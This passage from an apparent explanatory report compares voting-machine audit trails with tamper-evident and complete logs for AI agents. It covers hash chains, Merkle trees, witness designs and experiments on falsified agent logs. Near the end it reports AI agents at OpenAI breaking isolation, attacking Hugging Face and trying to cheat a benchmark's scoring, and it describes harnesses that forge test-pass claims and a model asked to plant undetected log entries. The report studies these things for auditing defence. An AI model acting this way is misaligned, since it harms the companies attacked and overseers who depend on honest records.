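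In Sarasota such logs would have shown whether the House race appeared for every voter and whether any summary screen contradicted an earlier choice. They would not have shown whether the machines were slow to respond to touch, one of the main suspicions there, because the design discards the timing, a limit Cordero and Wagner acknowledge. Even so, while the stored sets of choices that Saltman discussed let officials check the machine's addition, replaying the log would also let them check whether the machine recorded votes correctly, provided that the log is accurate.

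Cordero and Wagner say they do not know how to make the logger truly independent of the voting software. They assume that the machine runs the certified program, that the program contains no malicious code, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In their prototype, the logger and the voting program ran on the same computer, and only the rules of the programming language separated them. The voting program also had to call the logger to record each event. The researchers read the code to confirm that it did so at every relevant point, but any call a programmer had left out would have caused a gap in the log.

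They kept the logger to 110 lines of code so that reviewers could have some confidence in it. Storage was affordable. For a ballot with about 40 contests, they estimated that each machine would need 8 gigabytes of memory, which would have cost $80 at the time, or about 53 cents per voter for a single election.

Hardware can separate the two parts more firmly. Another system, Prime III, ran the machine's video and audio through a VHS recorder, which did not depend on the voting software. But the tape preserved the order and timing of the votes, which put their secrecy at risk. The point at which a device records along the path to the voter also matters. A copy of the image that the software sends to the display will look normal even if the cable is loose or the screen is damaged. Only something like a camera at the voter's eye level would capture what the voter saw.

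The replayable log is the closest of these voting records to an AI log. Both describe a sequence of events in detail, and both can be wrong if the software involved in those events fails to report them. A hash chain makes later changes to the log evident, but it would not reveal an event that was never logged. Moving the logger out of the software's control does help. Dai and colleagues found the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs through a second record kept outside the harness.

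Publishing Cordero and Wagner's logs would make vote-buying easier, because a voter could make a prearranged pattern of screen touches and later point to that session as proof of how he or she voted. The safest policy is to let only officials see the logs, but then the public has to rely on the officials' account of what the logs contain.

### Do voters look?

A paper trail avoids that reliance because voters can check their own paper before anyone else handles it, though most evidence suggests they check it poorly.

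In a 2007 doctoral thesis at Rice University, Everett tested the review screen that a DRE displays before the voter casts the ballot. She altered the screen so that it no longer matched participants' choices, and about two thirds of them did not notice, according to Princeton CITP. This makes it more plausible that thousands of people in Sarasota overlooked a red warning on the summary screen.

Voters do no better at checking printouts. Appel and Stark report two studies of ballot-marking devices. DeMillo and colleagues found that 47 percent of the voters they studied in a 2018 Tennessee election did not inspect their printed ballots at all, and the others looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. Bernhard and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled experiment in which the device changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only 7 percent of the participants noticed.

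That experiment used real voters in a mock election, and people may take more care when their own vote is at stake. The Tennessee study took place during a real election, but it measured how long people looked, not whether they would have caught an error.

Appel and Stark work out what a 7 percent detection rate would mean. Suppose that altered software tries to steal 5 percent of the votes in one contest. Of the affected voters, 7 percent notice and get a fresh ballot, so the theft succeeds for

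0.05 × 0.93 = 4.65 percent

of all voters. If each stolen vote goes to the opponent, the margin moves by 9.3 percentage points. Meanwhile only 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.35 percent of voters, or about one in 285, have anything to report to a poll worker.

Those complaints would prove little. A voter who says the machine printed the wrong name may be mistaken or lying, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking. Few officials would cancel an election because one voter in 285 complained.

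Appel and Stark consider software independence essential but too weak. If one voter spots a false printout, that detection satisfies the definition, even though officials have no evidence they can act on. With DeMillo, they propose two further tests. A system is *contestable* if it produces public evidence that the outcome cannot be trusted whenever a software fault makes the outcome wrong. It is *defensible* if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, even when some of the software has failed. In their view, hand-marked ballots pass both tests when officials store them securely, and ballot-marking devices pass neither.

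Low detection rates may not be permanent. Rivest suggested more voter education if too few people were checking. Castro cites an experiment with an audio trail, in which voters heard their choices read back through headphones while a separate recorder kept a copy. They were ten times as successful at finding planted errors as voters who read a paper receipt. Better checking would lead to more corrected ballots and more complaints. A cluster of complaints about one machine could give officials good reason to take it out of service, but a complaint would still not be proof.

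### The case against paper as the only remedy

Shamos told the 2004 House hearing that adding paper to an untrusted machine would not make it trustworthy. He granted that a printout deals very well with one kind of error, because it shows voters whether the machine read their choices correctly. But he objected that some 1.4 million poll workers might handle the paper before it was counted. Jim Adler, whose company sold VoteHere, used his mother as an example of another weakness, that voters may not check the printout. When she heard that she would have to compare it with the screen, she asked whether her vote would count if she didn't. He told her it would, and she saw no reason to bother.

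Castro developed the argument three years later. A voter wants to know that the machine understood the vote, that it recorded the vote correctly, and that the vote reached the final total. Paper helps with the first two, he wrote, but once the ballot drops into the box, the voter has no assurance that it will be counted. If the paper and the machine's memory disagreed, he added, officials would not know which to believe, and a thief could alter the paper and then blame the machine. As a warning, he cited Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate race in Texas. Six days after the runoff, Jim Wells County raised Johnson's total from 765 votes to 965, and Johnson won by 87.

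Robinson (2007), in *Response to ITIF Voting Report*, answered that a mismatch is useful because it warns officials that something has gone wrong. Sometimes the circumstances also show which record deserves more trust. The worst case is an error that nobody notices, which a paperless machine makes possible. Robinson added that we know about the cheating in Texas because people can recount paper ballots. Castro's own account suggests that a second record did expose the fraud, but that it was the list of people who had signed in to vote, not the ballots. The list was the strongest evidence because its last 200 names were in a different ink, in one person's handwriting and in alphabetical order.

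Robinson has the stronger argument about mismatches. Someone who wants to change a result without creating a mismatch must alter both the paper and the memory in the same way, which is harder than altering either alone. But Shamos and Castro were right that paper is not enough. Appel and Stark, who favour paper ballots, warn that a hand count of paper that was badly kept or falsified by a machine could replace a correct result with a wrong one.

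Whether the record must be on paper is a separate question. Shamos feared that a law requiring paper would end research into alternatives, since nobody could legally use the results. Princeton CITP replied that the federal guidelines then in preparation had an "innovation class" through which new technologies could win approval. Castro wanted Congress to require a verifiable audit trail without specifying paper, and the definition of software independence doesn't specify a medium either. A rule for AI logs could likewise require a record that the harness cannot falsify without detection and let developers choose the technology.

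A rule of that kind still has to exclude records that only look independent. One of Castro's alternatives was a second machine, perhaps from a different manufacturer, to verify and record each vote. Rivest and Wack had already rejected a similar proposal for the federal guidelines, because the voter would depend on two pieces of software and officials would struggle to ensure that the suppliers were really separate. Cryptographic systems could meet the definition, but the DREs already in polling places did not have them. Rubin told the House hearing that a paper trail was the only basis for relying on the results from those machines.

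## Tamper evidence and completeness: what a sealed log proves

Companies that run AI agents often describe their logs as "complete and tamper-proof", one of six common claims that Zhao (2026) examines in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The phrase combines two properties that need different evidence. A log is complete if it contains every event it should. "Tamper-proof" is too strong, because whoever holds a file can change it, but a log can be *tamper-evident*, meaning that others can detect a later change even if they can't prevent it. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident even when the harness is its only writer, but it can't make the log complete.

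### Hashes and chains

The usual seal relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole film. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) sets out the two properties that matter here. The hash must be easy to compute, and finding two different inputs with the same hash must take an impractical amount of computing. Someone who keeps only the hash of a document can therefore check years later whether a file is an exact copy of that document.

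In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it. If X_i is entry number i and C_i is its chained hash, then

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed blank value.

Here is a chain of four entries for the agent that emailed the supplier, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column shows what the hashes would be if someone changed the date in entry 2 to 27 November.

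| Entry | Content | Hash in the log | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the delivery schedule | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emailed the supplier: delivery on 20 November | a094 | 5d3b |
| 3 | Updated the order | 3fb2 | e817 |
| 4 | Closed the task | d6c8 | 90af |

Suppose someone edits only the date in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets 5d3b, but the log has a094. The editor can replace a094 with 5d3b so that entry 2 passes the check. But the harness used a094 to compute 3fb2, the hash of entry 3, so now entry 3 fails. Correcting entry 3 moves the mismatch to entry 4.

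### Rewriting a chain and cutting it short

Correcting entry 4 as well removes the mismatch. The last column of the table is a valid chain, and an auditor who receives only the edited file can't tell that another version existed. An operator who holds the whole log can make these corrections in moments, because hashes are quick to compute.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Entries 1 and 2, with their original hashes, still form a valid chain, which looks just like the log of an agent that stopped after sending the email. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's own log. Whoever administers the system controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so they could rewrite or shorten the log unnoticed. The chain protects the log only against accidents and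 people without that access.

The remedy is for the operator to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries, a step called anchoring. Suppose the outsider wrote down "d6c8, four entries". The rewritten chain ends in 90af, and the shortened one has only two entries, so neither matches the note. The outsider can't recover the emails from the hash, so the operator can keep their contents confidential.

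Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for AI agents and tampered with it at ten places in a run of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the ones at the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. These attacks left the later hashes unchanged, and an attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection every time. The researchers also tested *forks*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. The plain chain detected none of the ten forks, because each version is a valid chain. The system detected all ten when it also posted its hashes to a public blockchain, a ledger that no single company controls.

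Anchoring protects only the entries that came before the anchor. If an agent takes one action a second and the system anchors after every hundred actions, the operator can still alter up to 100 seconds of the log. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, excludes entries that someone deletes before the next anchor from its mathematical guarantees. An operator who wants more time can anchor late, so the outsider has to watch for missing anchors as well as wrong ones.

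### From the laboratory notebook to the Merkle tree

Haber and Stornetta took the laboratory notebook as their model. Inventors who may have to prove when they had an idea write daily entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leave none blank. A notary or manager regularly stamps or signs it. Removing or inserting a page leaves marks. Digital files have no sewn pages, so Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the files to one another.

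In one time-stamping scheme, a client sends the hash of a document to a service, which returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, and data from the previous client's certificate. The service later tells the client who made the next request. To backdate a document, the service would have to fit it between certificates that other clients already hold. Anyone who doubts a time-stamp can contact those clients in turn, following the chain in either direction.

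The service could still forge a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most persistent challenger. Publishing a hash where thousands of people will see it prevents this. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and shows Haber in 2018 with a copy of the New York Times containing Surety's current hash. Surety would have had to alter copies of that newspaper in other people's homes and libraries to rewrite its records from before that day.

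*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with logs kept on a machine that an attacker might take over, using a method the pair had set out a year earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine first shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate one entry, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or forge the entries that depend on them. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

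Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once an intruder takes over a machine, it writes whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries, but preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, and one of their examples is a paper printout. Cliff Stoll, an investigator they mention, had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose years before voters asked for paper trails.

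Their method also assumes that the logging machine is honest to begin with. In a dispute with an AI developer, however, the developer may have both a motive to alter the log and control of it from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made a more suitable assumption. In their model, a wholly untrusted party keeps the log, and outside auditors hold it to account by demanding proofs. (Wallach is the computer scientist who had criticized GAO's tests of the Sarasota machines.)

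A hash chain makes those proofs cumbersome. To show that entry 2 belongs to the chain ending in d6c8, the operator must supply every later entry too. A *Merkle tree* needs far less. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, which the tree hashes separately, then in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top:

```
                  top hash
                /          \
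      hash of 1 and 2    hash of 3 and 4
        /       \          /       \
    hash 1    hash 2   hash 3    hash 4
```

Changing any record changes every hash on the path above it, including the top one. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the record, hash 1, and the hash of 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with hash 1, combines that with the hash of 3 and 4, and compares the answer with the top hash, which the operator has already anchored.

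This proof of inclusion takes two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a million entries (2^20) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach used a more elaborate tree and needed about 3,100 bytes to prove that a randomly chosen entry was in a log of 80 million. A hash chain would have required an average of 40 million hashes. An AI company could also use a proof of inclusion to prove to a court that its log contained one customer's entry without revealing anyone else's.

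Their tree supports a second kind of proof, that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Any auditor who saved yesterday's top hash can demand this proof, and an operator who has rewritten the log since then can't produce it. To catch a fork, auditors must also compare the hashes they received, because the operator may have given them different ones.

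Crosby and Wallach point out that a log is no longer tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular hash, because the operator can then tamper with the entries behind that hash.

### VoteBox

Wallach had already worked on such logs for voting machines. In *Casting Votes in the Auditorium*, Sandler and Wallach objected that each machine was trusted to keep its own audit records, so if someone damaged or erased a machine, nobody could detect what had been lost. In *VoteBox*, Sandler, Derr and Wallach then described an experimental touchscreen machine that shares its log with neighbouring machines.

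The machines in a polling place form a private network. Each one broadcasts every event it would normally write to its own log, including the encrypted ballots, and all the others record it. Hash chains link the entries across machines, so an attacker who wants to hide a change has to alter the record on every machine.

In VoteBox, election officials send each polling place a secret launch code before the polls open, perhaps by telephone, and poll workers enter it to start the log. Every later hash depends on that code, so nobody can prepare a false log for the day in advance. When the polls close, poll workers send the final hash outside the building, which prevents anyone from rewriting the log that night.

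VoteBox's designers had real mishaps in mind. After a close 2006 primary in Webb County, Texas, a legal challenge revealed that officials had accidentally counted test votes and that someone had cleared some of the machines on election day, possibly erasing votes. VoteBox would have preserved the ballots if at least one machine in the polling place had survived.

The shared log can't show whether a machine encrypted the vote that the voter chose, so VoteBox also lets voters challenge the machine, as described earlier for end-to-end systems. But the log would probably have exposed the fault in Carteret County. In a VoteBox polling place, a poll worker authorizes each voter's session from a separate console, which broadcasts the authorization. If a voting machine lost the ballot, the log would contain an authorization with no matching ballot. The useful evidence comes from the console, which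 is a second source for the number of voters, and the hash chain only preserves that evidence.

### A sealed log can still be incomplete

Suppose instead that the storage unit in Carteret had sealed its ballots with a hash chain and sent the final hash to the state capital that evening. All 3,005 stored ballots would have passed every check. The chain would have contained no record of the 4,438 missing ballots, because a hash function works only on the data it receives.

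Crosby and Wallach's tree has the same limit, because it relies on clients to submit their events correctly. It can prove that search results are complete. If clients mark some entries as important, the operator can produce those entries with a proof that the log contains no others marked that way. But in an AI system the client would usually be the harness, so the proofs would cover only what the harness submitted.

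Financial auditors distinguish *occurrence*, which means that the recorded events happened, from *completeness*, which means that the records include every event. Zhao applies this distinction to claims about AI agents. In Zhao's scheme, a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. A claim that every action followed a policy can receive one of three verdicts.

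- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

Zhao then compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, and a person has approved both. In the second, it also sends a third, *c*, which nobody approved, and the harness leaves *c* out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so an auditor who must never be wrong can answer only "undecidable".

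Sealing the log doesn't help, because the hash chain covers only *a* and *b* in both histories. Every hash is therefore the same, including the one the outsider holds. The argument also works for a longer log, because the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action that the harness omitted. So no seal over the audited party's own entries can support a claim that all its actions complied. Dai and colleagues found the same limit in experiments.

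The proof makes some simplifying assumptions, but they mostly favour the operator. It assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, though a real harness could do both. A more serious objection is that Zhao requires a verdict that is correct in every possible history, whereas ordinary audits, such as risk-limiting audits of elections, accept some risk of error.

Accepting some risk would not rescue the sealed log, however. Suppose that an auditor who sees a particular log accepts the claim with probability p. Because the log is the same in both histories, p is the same as well. The auditor therefore fails to accept a true claim with probability 1 − p and accepts a false one with probability p. In the notation that Jamroga and colleagues use for election audits, this means

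ε + δ ≥ 1

which is no better than rejecting claims at random. An auditor could do better only with some reason to think that the harness omits little, and that reason would have to come from outside the log.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao applies the scheme to an invented firm that states, "a person approves every external email" sent by its document agent. The auditable version of the claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each must fall within a *grant*, a permission that a person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment.

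The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the permissions granted, and a mail gateway records every delivery to an outside address. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | Complied |
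| Second | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

The fourth email has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route that its harness does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account, in which case the claim doesn't cover the email. The gateway's count proves that the two records differ, as the list of early voters did in Carteret, but it doesn't identify the sender. The firm could identify the sender next time by having the gateway record which program connected to it.

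The third email is undecidable for a different reason. The hour of records that the firm lost may have included a grant. Zhao therefore treats the loss as a fault in record-keeping rather than a breach of the policy.

The second email is enough to refute the firm's claim that all the emails complied, whatever the auditor later learns about the others. The gateway delivered it, the agent's own log records that the agent sent it, and the server has no grant for it. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't count, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy requires a grant from the server.

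To support the claim, the auditor would have had to match every delivery in March with a grant and know that no email could leave the firm without passing the gateway. The agent's sealed log could not have established either. Although the log can help prove a violation it records, it can't rule out others.

Many real disputes would also be harder to audit than Zhao's example. The authorization server and the gateway are independent of the agent's team, but other teams at the same firm run them. Records from these systems could satisfy a manager who wanted to know what the agent had done. A customer or regulator who distrusted the whole firm would want at least one record from outside it, such as a log from the recipient's mail server.

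### Numbered entries from outside witnesses

Numbered pages were another safeguard in the inventor's notebook. If page 43 is missing, anyone can see the gap between 42 and 44. Numbering adds little protection when a harness numbers its own entries, because an action it leaves out never gets a number. If the action before the omission is entry 42, the action after it becomes entry 43.

In *HANSARD*, a design for systems in which many AI agents work together, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose that separate recording programs called witnesses should assign the numbers. Witnesses sit at five points that agents must pass through to act: calling a model, using a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The witnesses are not AI agents, so the text they record cannot give them instructions, and they keep their signing keys in protected hardware.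 Each witness numbers the events on its channel in order, links them in a hash chain and continually publishes its latest hashes in a public log.

Suppose the witness for tool calls has recorded events 41 to 44, and someone who controls the storage deletes event 43. The remaining entries jump from 42 to 44, and they can't renumber 44 without the witness's signing key. The gap proves that an event is missing, though it doesn't reveal what the agent did at that step. The system can raise an alarm as soon as event 44 arrives. If the missing event was the latest one, no gap appears until the agent acts again, so HANSARD still needs the published hashes to catch someone who deletes entries from the end of the log.

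The numbers cover only the channels that have a witness. Suppose an agent uses a tool to run a program that opens its own connection to a mail server and sends an email. The witness for tool calls gives the program a number, but if no witness watches the network connection, the email gets none and the sequence shows no gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept this limit and ask the company that deploys the system to publish, before the agents start work, a signed list of the channels it monitors and the unmonitored ones that it knows about. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that someone removed from evidence that nobody had arranged to collect, except on unmonitored channels that the company had overlooked and so left off the list.

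A dishonest operator might also control the witnesses and make them skip an event before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can defeat this within a single organization. At best, the false record will conflict with one kept elsewhere. They would therefore let a finding name a responsible person or company only if independent witnesses in different organizations supported it. HANSARD is so far only a design, and nobody has tested whether its witnesses could keep up with a busy system.

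In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the services an agent calls act as witnesses. In the supplier example, the mail server would sign a receipt for the message it accepted, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the receipt, because neither would have the server's key. The receipt would contain hashes of what the agent sent and what the server returned, so the owner would need a copy of the message to check its wording.

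Each receipt is good evidence that one action took place, but a collection of receipts doesn't show that there were no others. An agent leaves no receipt when it acts without calling a participating service. A service could also collude with the operator to withhold or falsify a receipt. Figuera adds that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. This may be the larger obstacle, since the method covers only the services that join.

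Another approach is to make the log harder for an agent to avoid. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to seal. They suggest that a future version could send every tool call through a gateway running in protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. An auditor could read that program and confirm that it logs every call. This would be stronger evidence than the operator's word, but the auditor would rely on a reading of the software, as Florida did when it asked a university team to examine the iVotronic's code.

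## How far AI agents' records can be checked today

Zhao's mail gateway belongs to an invented firm, and HANSARD is only a design. Two investigations from 2026 tested how far people can check the records of real agents. After auditing sixteen agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues ran experiments in which they falsified agents' records and measured who noticed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses records supplied by OpenAI to reconstruct a real incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

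### What the harnesses recorded

The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, so it left out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Dai and colleagues found that thirteen of the sixteen frameworks had no durable audit log. At most, these thirteen saved a session so that the agent could resume it, or kept a history that the harness rewrote in normal use. The other three had a log that the harness only added to, and one of them computed a checksum over its log.

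The two AI models that read the code had to cite the files that supported each verdict, and they agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. Two people rechecked 33 verdicts, none of them about audit logs, and agreed with the AI on 26, just under the 80 percent the researchers had required in advance. The models could have missed something, but the code is public, so anyone who knows of a counterexample can point to it.

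To test what a seal adds, the researchers added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider, then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, claiming that every test had passed. The chain was still valid in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent's logs were incomplete even without such interference. Of 28 runs, 19 had logs that lacked tool calls. The model made 412 calls across the 28 runs, and 37 of them (9 percent) were missing from the logs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several in one reply, and 14 because they contained a setting it did not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

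Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The other harnesses' logs were mostly accurate, at least on these tasks. But a reader with only the logs could not have told the 33 from the rest.

### What readers noticed

In the experiments, five of the sixteen harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice. Eight tasks recreated failures from working software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. The first 140 runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No run lasted longer than seven minutes.

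The readers were three AI models from different companies and 33 people. Readers received the harness's record of a run and two items the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the agent began, and the final changes to the code. The models had to determine what the agent had done, what fault it was dealing with and whether anyone had altered the record, and quote their evidence. Each person either did only one of these jobs or checked the models' work.

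The researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy in one place by removing a message, changing one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or adding an event that had never happened. They revised their editing script five times, until a Claude model shown the original and the copy side by side could not reliably pick out the copy. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to detect.

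| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The record helped the models find the fault. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17 percent of runs. The runs in the table were Claude's own, which might have helped it, but it also named the fault in 83 percent of DeepSeek's runs and 88 percent of GPT-5.5's. The harness's own log was not essential, since Claude still named the fault in 86 percent of its own runs when the researchers replaced that log with what their test environment had captured from outside.

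The readers were much worse at detecting alterations. Gemini caught the most altered records, but only by wrongly flagging two in five clean ones too. In election-audit notation, Claude's false-alarm rate ε plus its miss rate δ is 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.56, and the people's is 0.10 + 0.63 = 0.73. Both sums are below 1, which is better than chance, but an auditor who relied on either would have passed at least half of the altered records.

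The researchers then gave Claude and DeepSeek the false logs that aider had written, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude called 5 of 13 honest logs unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek called 11 of 14 honest logs unfaithful, and 8 of the 14 with a missing reply. The false-alarm and miss rates together (ε + δ) come to about 0.88 for Claude and 1.21 for DeepSeek. With so few logs, neither sum is clearly different from 1, the value expected from Zhao's argument when an omission leaves no trace.

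Readers caught an invented sentence more easily when they were looking for one. When asked about faithfulness, Claude flagged all 14 logs in which aider had added the claim about passing tests, and DeepSeek flagged 11. Both had reason to be suspicious because the logs contained no output from the supposed tests. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

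The models also overrated their evidence. Claude labelled 87 percent of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found that only 69 percent did. For Gemini the two figures were 96 and 41 percent, and for DeepSeek 94 and 48. Even the lower figures overstate how independent the evidence was, because they include tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. An AI auditor's claim to have corroborated a finding therefore needs checking too.

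### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. One was a logging proxy, a program between the harness and the model that copied every request and reply. The other recorded each program that started and each file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. It reported an omission if the log lacked a message that was in the ledger, and a fabrication or a rewrite if the log contained text that was not in the ledger. In the runs where aider added the claim about passing tests, for example, the ledger held nothing after the model's reply, so the program reported the extra sentence. It caught all 28 of aider's falsehoods.

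The ledger stores the text of each message, so an investigator can learn that a message is missing and also recover it. Checking against the ledger is therefore closer to comparing a DRE's memory with its paper trail than to counting the names on Carteret's list of early voters.

The program looks for exact matches, so it doesn't have to judge whether a passage seems suspicious. But a harness may legitimately write some text of its own, such as an error notice, so the program needs a short list of exemptions for each log format. Missing exemptions cause false alarms, and overly broad ones let real alterations go undetected.

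The results depend heavily on this list. In the first test on logs that the researchers had not used to develop the method, the program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy of it. The researchers reduced the false alarms to one by adding further exemptions, but they had already read the logs by then, so that figure is weak evidence of how the program would perform on new ones.

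They therefore fixed every rule before starting the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. On these, the program reported 64 of 66 alterations and found no added or changed text in any of the 84 clean logs. It reported missing messages in 15 of the clean logs, but those were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. The researchers later ran the remaining two harnesses under the same rules. The program reported 52 of 56 alterations and again found no added or changed text in the 56 clean logs.

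How much can 84 clean logs without a false alarm prove? If the program wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of clean logs, the chance of seeing none in 84 would be

(1 − 0.035)^84 ≈ 5 percent

so the true rate is probably lower than that, at least for short coding tasks on these three harnesses. Nor were the exemptions so generous that the program could never object. When the researchers compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from different tasks, it flagged all 199.

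Finally, they gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the exemptions and the ledger and asked it to add one false entry to each of 50 logs without being caught, then repeated the test with another 50. The program caught all 65 entries that contained new text. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same log and passed, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the text. This gap is serious because an agent's honest report that all tests pass becomes false if it reappears after a later change has broken something.

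The researchers closed the gap with a stricter rule that lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry. The new rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though DeepSeek had been told about the change. But it also flagged 2 of the 21 clean logs from one harness, both of which the original rule had passed.

### When the harness or the operator lies

These results assume that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route, and that the operator, the company running the whole system, is honest. Dai and colleagues tested what happens without those assumptions.

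In the early runs, the harness could have added entries to the ledger, though it never did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two recorders separate database accounts and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in the log. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to change any failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The false result therefore also entered the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The recorder on the computer still exposed the change, because the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, showed a failure. The comparison caught all 11 runs that had a failing result to change and flagged none of 14 honest runs.

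In two of the 14 runs with the lying harness, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude reported this correctly when it had only the harness's log. When the researchers also gave it the ledger, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed the fault in both runs, because the false result now appeared in two places. A person or model reading two records side by side can mistake repetition for confirmation, which is one reason to compare them mechanically.

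The remaining assumption is that the operator has not rewritten the ledger. OpenAI, which provided GPT-5.5, kept its own copies of the calls to the model, and the researchers retrieved all 708 for the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison program produced the same findings from either source. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so about a quarter had no outside copy to check against.

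A customer or regulator investigating a company that builds agents on someone else's model could use such copies today, if the provider still had them and agreed to release them. The copies contain only what passed between the harness and the model, so they would not have revealed the false test results that the exit codes exposed. They are also independent only if the provider and the operator are different companies. When an AI developer runs agents on its own model, it controls the provider's copy too.

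### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI filled all of these roles in July 2026, when it was running agents built on its own models and keeping the transcripts. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

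METR evaluates AI systems and their risks. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff extracted it. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth.

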